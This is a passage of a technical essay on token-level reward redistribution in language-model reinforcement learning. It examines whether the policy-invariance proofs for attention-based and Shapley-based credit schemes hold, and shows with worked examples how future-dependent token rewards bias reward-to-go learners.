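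RUDDER estimates the expected scores with a long short-term memory network, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time. The network predicts the final return at every step, and each step's reward is the change in the prediction. The predictions can be wrong, so RUDDER adds a correction at the end equal to the actual return minus the rewards already assigned. RED needs no correction because the last value it uses is the score itself.

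Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that, in general, an optimal redistribution cannot have Markovian rewards, so they introduce the wider class of processes. Their proof constructs a process with at least as many state–action pairs at one step as at the next, but in a tree of text the number grows. The two-token example has two pairs at the first step and four at the second, and the optimal rewards in the table depend only on the state and the next token. For text, then, an optimal redistribution can have Markovian rewards.

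They object that potential-based shaping keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can still be exponentially slow. For text, how strong this objection is depends on the potential. If Φ is 0 at the prompt and at the end, and the expected final score under the current policy everywhere else, shaping produces exactly the optimal redistribution in the table.

But that potential changes as the policy learns. *Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on predicting response length token by token, notes that the standard guarantee assumes a fixed potential and doesn't directly apply to one that changes with the policy. RED's potential stays fixed as long as the trainer leaves the reward model unchanged.

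### The same construction for turns of a conversation

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the construction to whole turns of a conversation. Each scenario has two versions that differ in one private fact, and no plan is correct in both. In one scenario, Maya asks her colleague Leo for help with a client pitch. Leo should review her slides if she can attend and present in her place if she can't.

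The reward arrives when the conversation ends and both participants record the plan they agreed on. It is 0.8 if the records match and the plan works, plus 0.2 if the conversation supports the plan. To spread this reward over the turns, Kang and colleagues ask the language model after each turn what plan it would record. The potential is 0.25 if that plan works in its own version of the scenario. Once the private fact is available in both conversations, they add 0.10 if only that plan works there, and subtract 0.10 if only the plan from the other version does.

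They set the potential to 0 at the start and end, with γ = 1. In their worked example, the original rewards for three turns are 0, 0 and 1, and the potentials after the first two turns are 0.25 and 0.35.

| Turn | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 − 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.35 − 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 − 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The classical theorem as stated does not cover this potential, which depends on the conversation, a plan the model samples at random, and a second conversation from the other version of the scenario. The argument still works if the potential before each turn is fixed by the time the model chooses its reply. The rewards from that turn onward then sum to the final reward minus a potential that is the same for every possible reply. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) uses the same reasoning for potentials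 that depend on the history, and also requires a terminal potential of zero.

This condition could fail at the step where a separate language model reads the recorded dialogue to find when a participant first revealed the private fact. If later turns influenced the model's answer, the potential at an earlier turn would depend on them. The redistributed rewards would still add up to the final reward, so RUDDER's theorem would still apply, but the comparison between replies at each turn might change.

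Kang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model once with the original reward and once with the redistributed one, using 384 conversations each time. Before training, the model passed both checks on 20.4% of 240 test tasks. It passed both on 25.0% after training with the original reward and on 28.3% after training with the redistributed one, a difference of eight tasks. Every conversation has the same total reward under both methods, so if the redistribution caused this difference, it did so by changing how the model learned.

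## Do the published proofs for attention and Shapley splits show what they claim?

Three published methods divide the reward model's score according to how much each token contributed to it. Each has a proof of policy invariance that cites potential-based shaping. The conclusions hold for the rewards these methods use in practice if γ = 1 and "optimal" means the highest expected return from the prompt. But the rewards are not potential differences, because a token's share depends on the text that follows it. The optimal policy stays the same because each response's shares add up to its score.

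### How Attention Based Credit sets the shares

In Attention Based Credit, Chan and colleagues take the attention weights from the reward model's final layer, average them over the layer's parallel "heads", and rescale them so that the weights on the response's own tokens sum to 1. Token aₜ has weight αₜ and earns αₜR on top of the sparse reward:

dₜ = αₜR + rₜ

The network already computes the attention weights, so the method adds almost no computation. It requires the reward model and the language model to tokenize text the same way. Because attention weights are never negative, every token in a response gets a reward of the same sign, so even a good phrase is penalized if the response scores below zero.

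For the two-token example, suppose the weights are as follows.

| Response | Score R | Weights on the two tokens | αR, first token | αR, second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.5 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| AD | 1.0 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| BD | 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

### The potential in Proposition 3.1

Proposition 3.1 of Chan and colleagues is that any policy optimal for the new reward is also optimal for the sparse one. The proof is short. To apply the 1999 theorem with γ = 1, it needs a potential that rises by αₜR when the model writes aₜ. It proposes

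Φ(s) = R × (sum of the attention weights on the tokens so far),

which rises by exactly that amount.

The last step goes wrong because a potential must have a single value for the state after A (the prompt followed by A), but R and the weights don't exist until the response is finished. The formula gives that state a value of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 if C follows and 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 if D follows.

No other formula for the potential would work, because Φ(after A) − Φ(prompt) must equal the reward for A, and that reward is 1.2 in one response and 0.4 in the other.

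Researchers have widened the class of potentials since 1999. Jenner and colleagues list versions that depend on the action as well as the state, on the current time step, or on both. None of these helps here, because in text the next state already contains the action and the number of tokens so far, while the attention potential depends on tokens the model has not yet chosen.

### Greedy decoding and averages

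Chan and colleagues partly anticipate this. They define R as the score of the response the language model would produce by continuing from the current text. Under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable token, there is only one such continuation. When the model samples tokens instead, they suggest averaging over continuations.

Both definitions make the reward for A independent of what actually follows, but the token rewards no longer sum to the response's score. Suppose the most probable token is C after A and D after B. Greedy decoding then gives A the reward it would get if C followed, which is 1.2. If the model writes D instead, D gets 0.6, and the rewards for AD total 1.8, although the response scores 1.0. Averaging over the coin-flip policy's continuations gives A 0.8, halfway between 1.2 and 0.4, so the rewards for AD total 1.4.

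| Response | Score | Shares from the finished response | Shares from greedy continuations | Shares averaged over continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 | 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 |
| AD | 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 | 1.2 + 0.6 = 1.8 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 |
| BC | 0.4 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45 |
| BD | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55 |

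With greedy or averaged continuations, AD scores higher than AC on the attention shares. Adding the sparse reward reverses the order in this example, with AC at 3.0 and AD at 2.8 in the greedy case. But if the reward model's weight on D had been 0.9, AD would still have scored higher, at 3.1.

The proof uses the same R and the same weights before and after each step, so it does not account for mismatches between a token's reward and the change in potential. Under greedy decoding, R and the weights stay the same only if the model writes the token that greedy decoding would have picked. For example, going from A to AD lowers the proposed potential from 1.2 to 1.0, but the reward for D is +0.6. The theorem requires the reward to match the change in potential for every token the model could write, because whether a token is optimal depends on how it compares with the alternatives.

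Averaging does preserve the value of the policy whose continuations set the rewards. After A, the coin-flip policy earns 1.1 or 1.4 with equal chance, and the mean of 1.25 is its correct value there. This holds only while the same policy collects the rewards. Training changes the policy and therefore the rewards, but the 1999 theorem compares policies under a single fixed reward.

In practice, both the weights and the score come from the finished response. Chan and colleagues describe a trainer that receives a list of token rewards for each response, and in their experiments these rewards add up to the same total as under the sparse reward. So the actual method meets the condition on the sum but fails the prefix-only condition.

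### A terminal potential of R

Even if the potential were a function of the prefix, it would have the wrong value at the end of the response. The weights sum to 1 over a complete response, so Φ equals R there. The attention shares therefore add R to a return that already contains the sparse reward, for a total of 2R. In the example, the four responses return 3.0, 2.0, 0.8 and 1.2.

The optimum survives because doubling is a positive scaling, not because of the potential form. (Doubling the score is no longer harmless once there is a KL penalty that doesn't double with it.)

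A difference in setup may explain why the proof has no condition on the value of Φ at the final state. Klassen's version of the theorem has a single final state in the undiscounted case, so the value of Φ there shifts every return by the same amount. Chan and colleagues allow a separate final state for each finished text, and their potential has a different value at each.

### Why the mixed reward is safe, even without the sparse part

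Chan and colleagues often use a mixture instead, which they introduce partly to keep the total from growing. With weight w on the attention shares, the reward is

dₜ = wαₜR + (1 − w)rₜ.

They argue that Proposition 3.1 still applies because (1 − w)rₜ is the original reward times a positive constant. This argument does not cover w = 1, where the constant is zero, although they also report strong results for that setting.

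At w = 1, the argument would start from a reward of zero, for which every policy is optimal, and add a potential difference. If that addition preserved the optimal policies, every policy would also be optimal for the attention shares alone. But AC earns 1.5 from those shares and AD only 1.0. The contradiction arises because the terminal potential differs between the two responses.

Adding up the token rewards gives a better argument. The weights sum to 1, so the total is wR + (1 − w)R = R for every w from 0 to 1. Every response therefore keeps its original return, and so does every policy. The argument doesn't depend on attention, because any weights that sum to 1 over each response would work, including equal ones.

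The mixture also removes the problem at the end of the response. Let Φ be wR times the total attention on the tokens so far while the response is unfinished, and 0 once it ends. Shaping the sparse reward with this Φ gives the last token R − wR(1 − αₜ), which equals wαₜR + (1 − w)R. The remaining obstacle for the attention mixture is that Φ depends on later tokens.

### SHAP and LIME: three versions of one reward

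Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, replace attention with methods designed to explain a network's output. LIME and SHAP hide different subsets of the tokens, observe how the score changes, and fit a simple sum to the results:

score ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … (one term for each token that is visible)

The baseline φ₀ is the value with every token hidden, and φᵢ is the contribution of token i. SHAP's contributions are Shapley values. In a worked example, the reward model scores "I like apples" at 2.1 and the fully hidden text at 0. The contributions are about 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, which sum to 2.1 apart from rounding.

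Koo and colleagues then mix these explanations with the sparse reward, using weights that sum to 1. They choose the weights by Bayesian optimization, an automatic search that involves training with various settings and comparing the validation scores. In Proposition 1, they claim that every additive explanation of this kind is potential-based shaping and therefore preserves the optimum.

The paper contains three different rewards, and the proposition concerns only one of them:

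| Version | Explanation part of token i's reward | Its sum over the response |
|---|---|---|
| The general formula, with φᵢ as the token score | φᵢ × R | (R − φ₀) × R |
| The proof | φᵢ | R − φ₀, approximately |
| The training procedure | (softmax share of token i) × R | R |

Taken literally, the general formula is unsafe. With a baseline of 0, it gives a reward of R², so a response that scores −2 receives 4, while a response that scores 1 receives only 1.

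The training procedure avoids this with a softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. For "I like apples", the shares are about 0.21, 0.29 and 0.50, and the rewards are 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05. This is Attention Based Credit with weights from a different source, so it is safe for the same reason. The softmax also discards the signs, so a token that lowered a positive score still gets a positive reward.

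The proof begins by assuming what it needs to show, that the new reward is the old one plus a potential-based term. It then defines Φ as w times the sum of the contributions so far, so the potential rises by wφᵢ at token i, as required. (It also calls this weight w₂, although the general formula uses w₁ for the explanations.) But both explanation methods compute φᵢ by hiding parts of the complete response, so the potential of an unfinished text again depends on how the text continues.

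The proof's total is only approximate, which could matter if anyone used the contributions without the softmax. LIME fits the contributions by regression, so their sum can differ from the actual score. If they added up to 1.2 for AC and 1.3 for AD, a reward made only of them would favour AD. Exact Shapley values avoid this error, but they add up to R − φ₀, and subtracting the baseline φ₀ is safe only if it depends on nothing but the prompt. φ₀ may also change with the length of the response, because a longer response has more hidden positions.

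Finally, Koo and colleagues leave the sparse part of the mixture out of their proof, arguing that linear transformations preserve the optimal policy. This holds only when the multiplier is positive, so the proof doesn't cover one of their runs, in which the search gave the sparse score a weight of zero. That run was still safe because its softmax shares sum to 1, which makes the total right.

### SCAR: a correct proof of equal returns

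Cao and colleagues also use Shapley values, but directly as rewards. They cut the response into units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. The value of a set of units is the reward model's score when the other units are blanked out. A unit's Shapley value is the average amount by which it raises the score, taken over every order in which the units could be added. The last token of each unit receives that unit's Shapley value.

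Two units have two possible orders. Suppose the reading is 0.9 for A alone, 0.3 for C alone and 0.5 for D alone, and the empty text has value 0.

| | AC | AD |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the first token if added first | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gain from the first token if added second | 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2 | 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Shapley value of the first token | 1.05 | 0.7 |
| Shapley value of the second token | 0.45 | 0.3 |
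| Total | 1.5 | 1.0 |

A earns 1.05 if C follows and 0.7 if D follows. A's reward depends on what follows it because the Shapley split also counts the orders in which A joins after its successor. If only the order of writing counted, A would earn 0.9 in both responses, C would earn 0.6 and D 0.1, which are the rewards RED gives with the prompt's potential set to 0.

In Theorem 3.1, Cao and colleagues claim that a policy is optimal after the split if and only if it was optimal before. In the appendix, they set out to prove this by potential-based shaping, by showing that the added reward is a potential difference. They write the added reward as w times the Shapley reward at each step, minus wR at the last token. The next step would be to name a Φ, but they turn to the total return instead.

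The rest of the proof is sound. Shapley values are efficient, meaning that they add up to the value of the full set of players. The added rewards therefore sum to wR − wR = 0, so every response keeps its original return, every policy keeps its expected return, and the same policies are best. This holds for w = 1, which Cao and colleagues used for summarisation, and for w = 0.8, which they used on their other two tasks. The theorem is stated for a general γ, but the proof sets γ = 1.

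No potential on prefixes could have filled the gap, because the reward for A takes two values. The paper's conclusion still attributes policy invariance to potential-based shaping. Shuyuan Zhang, one of SCAR's authors, repeats the theorem without giving a potential in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025).

Efficiency makes the Shapley shares sum to R because Cao and colleagues define the value of the empty set as 0. If a program instead used the score for fully blanked-out text, the shares would sum to R minus that score, which might vary with length, as with φ₀.

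Exact Shapley values require scoring all 2ᴺ subsets of N units, so Cao and colleagues approximate them with Owen values, which sort the units into groups and consider fewer subsets. Like Shapley values, Owen values add up to the full score. But the formula Zhang prints for them omits the sum over subsets of a unit's own group. It would give each member the whole group's contribution, so a group of three would have its contribution counted three times. The equal-returns proof would not apply to rewards computed that way.

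### What equal returns guarantee

The argument in SCAR's appendix is close to RUDDER's theorem and does not require a potential. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) proves the same result for processes in which the learner sees only part of the state.

*RREDCoT* (2026), which redistributes rewards over segments of a model's reasoning, explicitly requires its shares to sum to 1 so that the return stays the same. According to the paper, several variants of GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, weight their rewards without meeting this condition and so change the optimal policy. In the two-token example, if the shares summed to 1 for AC and 2 for AD, the returns would be 1.5 and 2.0, and the optimal policy would choose AD. If the shares summed to 2 for every response, as they do in Attention Based Credit before mixing, the optimal policy would not change.

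Other papers have repeated the claim about potentials. Cao and colleagues write that Attention Based Credit preserves optimality through potential-based shaping, and Koo and colleagues build their potential in the same way as Chan and colleagues. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) is more cautious. It trains a separate transformer to predict the return and derives a reward for each step from the transformer's attention, but acknowledges that work within the potential-based framework can offer stronger guarantees.

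Equal totals preserve only the ranking of whole responses, whereas a true potential would also keep C 0.5 ahead of D after A. With the attention shares alone, C earns 0.3 and D earns 0.6, and the difference that favours AC comes from the reward for A. A learner that counts only the rewards from the current token onwards would ignore that reward when choosing between C and D.

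## What goes wrong when a token's reward depends on later tokens?

If a split keeps every response's total reward the same, the best response stays the best. But many training algorithms adjust each token using its reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards, rather than the total. When an earlier token's reward depends on what the model writes later, these algorithms can learn the wrong response even though every total is right.

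Consider this split of the scores in the two-token example:

| Response | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| AD | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BC | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| BD | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each response's total equals the reward model's score, so AC is still the best response. But the split assigns A the 1.5 that came from writing C, so after A, the reward-to-go is 0 for C and 1.0 for D. A learner that compares these two numbers makes D more likely.

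Once the model always writes D after A, starting with A returns 1.0 and starting with B returns at most 0.6. The learner therefore settles on AD, which returns 0.5 less than AC. More samples would not help, because the rewards-to-go after A contain no noise.

A learned value function does not help either. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) introduced the advantage estimator normally used in proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. In its simplest setting, the estimator subtracts the value of the current state from the reward-to-go. With this split, the value after A is 0.5 under the coin-flip policy. Subtracting 0.5 from the reward-to-go of both C and D leaves their order unchanged, so C still ranks below D, with an advantage of −0.5 against +0.5. The true advantages are +0.25 for C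 and −0.25 for D.

At the first token, A's average advantage is the same as under the sparse reward. A's reward averages 0.75, the value afterwards is 0.5, and the value at the prompt is 0.875, so the advantage is 0.75 + 0.5 − 0.875 = 0.375.

### The missing term

Policy gradient methods change the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return J fastest. At token aₜ, divide the return into Pₜ, the rewards for all earlier tokens, and Gₜ, the reward-to-go. With γ = 1, the exact gradient is

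∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × (Pₜ + Gₜ) ]

Here ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) is the change in the parameters that makes aₜ more likely in state sₜ, and the return determines how strongly to apply it. Schulman and colleagues list the total reward and the reward-to-go as interchangeable multipliers. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason for dropping Pₜ: an action can affect only the rewards that come after it. A future-dependent split breaks this rule, because writing C changes the earlier reward for A from 0 to 1.5.

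The algebra depends on the same fact. If Pₜ depends only on sₜ, it is a constant while we average over the next token, and the average is

Pₜ × Σₐ π(a|sₜ) ∇log π(a|sₜ) = Pₜ × ∇ Σₐ π(a|sₜ) = Pₜ × ∇1 = 0.

The first step uses π∇log π = ∇π, and the second uses the fact that the probabilities always sum to 1. If Pₜ varies with aₜ, we cannot move it outside the sum. A learner that uses only the reward-to-go then leaves out

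M = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Pₜ ].

In the example, let p be the probability of writing C after A. Once the model has written A, the expected total reward is 1.5p + 1.0(1 − p), which grows by 0.5 per unit of p. The expected reward-to-go is 1.0(1 − p), which shrinks by 1.0 per unit of p. It leaves out the expected reward for A, 1.5p, whose growth of 1.5 per unit of p accounts for the difference.

The same calculation works for the other splits of these scores. Each number below is the amount for C minus the amount for D, after A:

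| Split | Gap in A's reward (missing term) | Gap in reward-to-go | Gap in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The split above | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Attention shares | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley shares | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| RED | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The Shapley shares and the even split keep C ahead here but shrink its lead. Only RED, which computes each token's reward from the prefix alone, preserves the full lead.

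Schulman and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that an estimator may subtract any function of the states and actions before aₜ without biasing the gradient. Dropping the earlier rewards subtracts Pₜ from the total, so it adds no bias when Pₜ depends only on those states and actions. Mesnard and colleagues add that subtracting something the action influences generally does bias the gradient.

A learner can't rely on averaging to remove the future-dependent part of a reward as if it were noise, because that part can depend on the model's own choices. The variation in A's reward, for example, comes from the choice between C and D. Averaging it gives A 0.75 and leaves C at 0 and D at 1.0. Arjona-Medina and colleagues come close to treating such variation as noise. They considered dividing a predicted return using integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods for explaining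 a network's output that both use information from later in the sequence. They write that the resulting rewards can be viewed as random but tend to have high variance, and they prefer differences between successive predictions.

They also write that even a non-optimal redistribution ensures correct learning, because it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The split above is such a redistribution, and a learner that estimates Q-values from its rewards-to-go would still choose D.

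### An even split over responses of different lengths

An even split gives every token a reward of R/T, where R is the response's total reward and T is its number of tokens. This reward depends on later tokens because T isn't known until the response ends. If two responses share their first five tokens and differ from the sixth onwards, those five tokens can receive different rewards in each response.

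| | Ten-token response | Twenty-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Reward per token | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Sum for the first five tokens | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward-to-go at the sixth token | 0.5 | 0.6 |

A learner that uses the reward-to-go prefers the longer, worse response when the two responses share enough of their opening tokens. After t tokens, the remaining reward is R(1 − t/T), so the error grows as the responses share more text. The better response still has the higher reward-to-go after three shared tokens, at 0.70 against 0.68, but has the lower one after four, at 0.60 against 0.64.

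When scores are negative, the bias favours short responses. If both responses scored −1.0, the shorter would have −0.5 still to come and the longer −0.75. The bias also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scale. Adding 5 to both original scores does not change which response is better, but it raises the rewards-to-go to 3.0 and 4.35, which greatly strengthens the preference for the longer response.

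### Shares applied directly to the update

Some recent methods leave the reward unchanged and apply the shares to the update instead. *ARCA* (2026) multiplies each token's update by the advantage of the whole response and by a weight, and the weights sum to 1 over the response. In *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026), the weights average to 1, so credit moves between tokens without changing the response's total. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) also allocates shares of the update within each response.

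Redistributing reward across tokens can change the gradient even when the total credit stays the same. A weight that depends only on sₜ scales the updates for all possible tokens in that state by the same positive number, so their ranking doesn't change. A weight that depends on aₜ or on later tokens scales those updates by different amounts, which can change the ranking.

Which token gets the larger reward can then depend on the baseline, the average score that the algorithm subtracts. Suppose the second token's weight is 0.2 in AC and 0.6 in AD, as in the attention example. With a baseline of 0.875, C gets 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.875) = 0.125 and D gets 0.6 × (1.0 − 0.875) = 0.075. With a baseline of 0.5, C gets 0.2 and D gets 0.3. Without the weights, C gets 0.5 more than D whatever the baseline is.

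In *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their own method has this problem. At each token, the model that wrote the response makes two predictions, one from the preceding text alone and one that also uses the rest of the response and the result of an automatic check. The token's weight measures how far the two predictions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Wu and colleagues note that because this weight depends on the sampled response, the baseline's contribution need not average to zero, and they call their objective a "weighted surrogate".

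### The condition that Forbes and colleagues prove

In their 2024 paper on exploration bonuses, Forbes and colleagues allow the potential to depend on anything, including the learner's whole history. The added reward is still Fₜ = γΦₜ₊₁ − Φₜ, so from step t to the final step N it telescopes to

γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φₜ.

By their Theorem 1, the optimal policies stay the same if, for every t, the expected value of this expression does not depend on the action aₜ.

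For a sum-preserving split with γ = 1, the added reward from token aₜ onwards is Gₜ − R, which equals −Pₜ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The theorem therefore requires that the expected value of Pₜ, the sum of the earlier rewards, not depend on the current token. This condition also makes the missing term zero. In the example, the condition fails after A, because the added reward from the second token onwards is −1.5 if that token is C and 0 if it is D. The condition holds at the prompt, because the added rewards sum to 0 for every response.

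The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Shapley shares violate it, with −1.05 for C and −0.7 for D, yet C stays ahead.

By Theorem 2, the condition of Theorem 1 holds when a trainer takes all the bonuses back at the last step, provided that the bonuses are future-agnostic (Assumption 1). The theorem needs this assumption. If a trainer starts from the sparse reward, gives A a bonus of 1.5 only if C follows, and takes the bonus back at the last token, the result is the split at the start of this section. Forbes and colleagues note that empowerment, a well-known bonus, breaks the assumption because it rewards states partly according to the learner's future actions.

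They then extend the method to a whole class of shaping rewards, Generalized Reward Matching. A designer chooses what fraction of each bonus to take back at each step, subject to two rules:

- The fractions for each bonus must sum to 1.
- No part of a bonus may be taken back before the step that pays it.

With future-agnostic bonuses, the rewards in this class are exactly the potential-based shaping rewards that meet the condition of Theorem 1. For example, a trainer could add a bonus to a token's reward and subtract it ten tokens later, or at the end of the response if that comes sooner.

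Forbes and colleagues tested this ten-step delay in a grid world where a learner must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one setting, learners with the plain exploration bonus ended up averaging 60.5 steps per attempt, because the bonus rewarded them for taking longer. Learners with the delayed deduction averaged 37.1 steps.

### A method that protected only the first action

An earlier guarantee in the shaping literature held at the start but failed afterwards. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any reward, such as a person's advice, into potential-based shaping. The learner builds a potential Φ(s, a) from the advice while learning the task. They claimed that this shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged as long as Φ starts at zero.

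*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, identifies a mistake in the 2015 proof. When the shaping rewards telescope from time t, they lower an action's value by Φₜ(s, a), the potential at that time. The proof instead used the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), which is correct only for the first state and action the learner visits. After that, Φₜ can differ between actions, so subtracting it can change their ranking.

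An experiment confirmed the failure on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and advice that favoured moves away from it. The 2015 method never settled on the best route, whether the initial rate of random exploration was 10%, 30% or 50%. Nobody had noticed the failure before because the method's original experiments used only helpful advice.

In a token split, the problem comes from later tokens rather than from a potential that changes during learning. In both cases, though, the adjustment cancels at the first step, which does not prove that it cancels at later steps.

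### Repairs

Several repairs put C back ahead of D after A. The table applies four of them to the example, where ε is a small positive number.

| Repair | Amount credited to C | Amount credited to D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response return for every token | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Prefix-only scoring (RED) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Potential fitted to predict credit | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Action-dependent correction | 0.5 | 0.5 − ε | ε |

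Using the whole return for every token restores the missing term exactly. Han and Hu show that the gradient also stays unbiased if the trainer subtracts any baseline that is independent of the response given the prompt. But if the split preserves the sum, the whole return is just the score, perhaps plus a constant. The repair is then safe because it cancels the redistribution and gives every token the same signal as before the split.

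Prefix-only scoring still redistributes reward across tokens, and later tokens cannot change the reward for earlier ones. However, the trainer can no longer use the rest of the response to evaluate an earlier token.

A fitted potential recovers some of that information. The trainer computes attention or Shapley shares for many finished responses, then trains a predictor to estimate, from the prefix alone, the total credit its tokens will receive. Each token before the last gets the change in this prediction as its reward, and the last token gets whatever brings the total to R. In the example, A's credit averages 0.75, so the predictor gives A 0.75. C then gets 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 and D gets 1.0 − 0.75 = 0.25. If the predictor wrongly gave A 0.3, C would get 1.2 and D would get 0.7, so C would still get 0.5 more than D.

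Without the final adjustment, replacing each share by its average over continuations would leave C at 0 and D at 1.0. Refitting the predictor can also cause errors. Bahrpeyma points out that the terms stop cancelling if a trainer recomputes one of the two potentials in a difference with a later version of the predictor and keeps the old value of the other. Computing all the rewards for a response with the same version avoids this.

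Mesnard and colleagues offer two ways to use hindsight without bias, but neither suits a single response well. One multiplies the hindsight term by the action's probability under the policy divided by its probability given the hindsight information. This works only if the information doesn't rule out any action the policy might have taken. A reward of 1.5 for A means that C followed, which rules out D. Attention weights probably identify the next token too, since two different continuations will rarely produce identical weights.

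Their other approach uses only hindsight information that is independent of the action. In their example, a girl joins a soccer game with strangers, plays badly and wins because a teammate is excellent. She can take the teammate's skill into account afterwards, because her own play did not cause it. In a single response, the text after a token is the model's own continuation of it, so little of the hindsight information is independent of that token.

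### Fading the split out, or correcting it

Behboudian and colleagues tried to repair the 2015 method by adding the current potential back whenever the learner chooses an action. This restored the optimal policy, but learning with good advice was then slower than learning without advice. They proposed a simpler method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which keeps the original reward and lets the advice influence only the choice of actions. The weight on the advice falls to zero during training.

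A trainer could do something similar by mixing attention shares with the sparse reward. With weight w on the attention shares, C's lead over D in reward-to-go is 0.5 − 0.8w, so C is ahead once w falls below 0.625. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* instead starts with uniform credit and increases the share assigned by relevance, so any bias from the weights would be larger later in training.

A drawback of fading is that someone must decide how long to trust the advice. Behboudian and colleagues used a fast decay for bad advice and a slow one for good advice on their small grid, but a trainer may not know which kind they have.

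*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces the action-dependent correction, which does not require future-agnostic bonuses. The method keeps separate value estimates for the original reward and the bonus. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would make a worse-than-average action look at least average, or a better-than-average one look worse than average.

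In the example, the bonus (the split minus the sparse reward) is −1.5 for C and 0 for D. Before any correction, the average combined reward after A is 0.5. C is better than average under the original reward, so the method raises its combined reward from 0 to 0.5. D is worse than average, so the method lowers its combined reward from 1.0 to just below 0.5. C's combined reward is now higher than D's again, but only by ε, which the designer may set as small as they like.

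This repair needs good estimates of the original action values, but a trainer who knew that C is worth 1.5 and D is worth 1.0 could train on those numbers directly. The proof also assumes that training never settles on an unstable policy. A policy is unstable if changing its action in a single state produces a policy that does better under any mixture of the two. The method was tested only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards. All three versions scored higher on average than a plain exploration bonus, but only one improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.038). In the same test, the fading method did well at first, then lost ground as its bonus approached zero.

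### Has anyone measured the bias in a language model?

There appears to be no published measurement of the effect of future-dependent weights. Chen and colleagues report that their method trained an 8-billion-parameter model between 1.21 and 2.30 times as fast as GRPO. Accuracy was similar overall, but higher on mathematics and lower on programming and simulated household tasks. Their method also samples one response per prompt where GRPO samples eight, and they trained each method with a single random seed, so these results cannot isolate the effect of the weights.

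A researcher could estimate the missing term for a split reward directly by holding the model fixed, sampling many responses, and averaging ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) × Pₜ over them. For a prefix-only split, this average should be zero apart from sampling error.

A simpler check is to take one prefix and two candidate next tokens, sample many continuations of each, and compare the tokens' difference in average reward-to-go with their difference in average score. If the two differences have opposite signs, the redistributed rewards train the model to prefer the token with the lower average score.

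## How does the discount factor affect the guarantee?

So far, γ has been 1, so a reward counted the same wherever it fell in the response. When γ is below 1, the reward for token aₜ is multiplied by γᵗ in the return. Two splits with the same total can then have different returns, so a split whose rewards add up to the score can still change which policy is optimal.

### The shaping term needs the return's discount

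Klassen defines γ as part of the decision process, alongside the states, actions and rewards, so a trainer can't choose a separate γ for the shaping term. The loss of Φ on leaving a state comes one step after the gain on reaching it, so the loss has one more factor of γ in the return. The two cancel only if the shaping term also multiplies the gain by γ.

If a trainer uses some other number g in the shaping term, the result is

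gΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (g − γ)Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping. The rest is an extra reward for reaching s′, proportional to the potential of s′, which later steps do not cancel.

*Length Value Model* lists equal discounts among the assumptions behind the guarantee. It proposes using a prediction of the remaining length as the potential, on a scale from nearly −1 (far from the end) to 0 (finished). If k tokens remain, the exact value is −(1 − gᵏ), where g is the length model's own discount. The task reward may have a different discount, so a mismatch would be an easy mistake to make.

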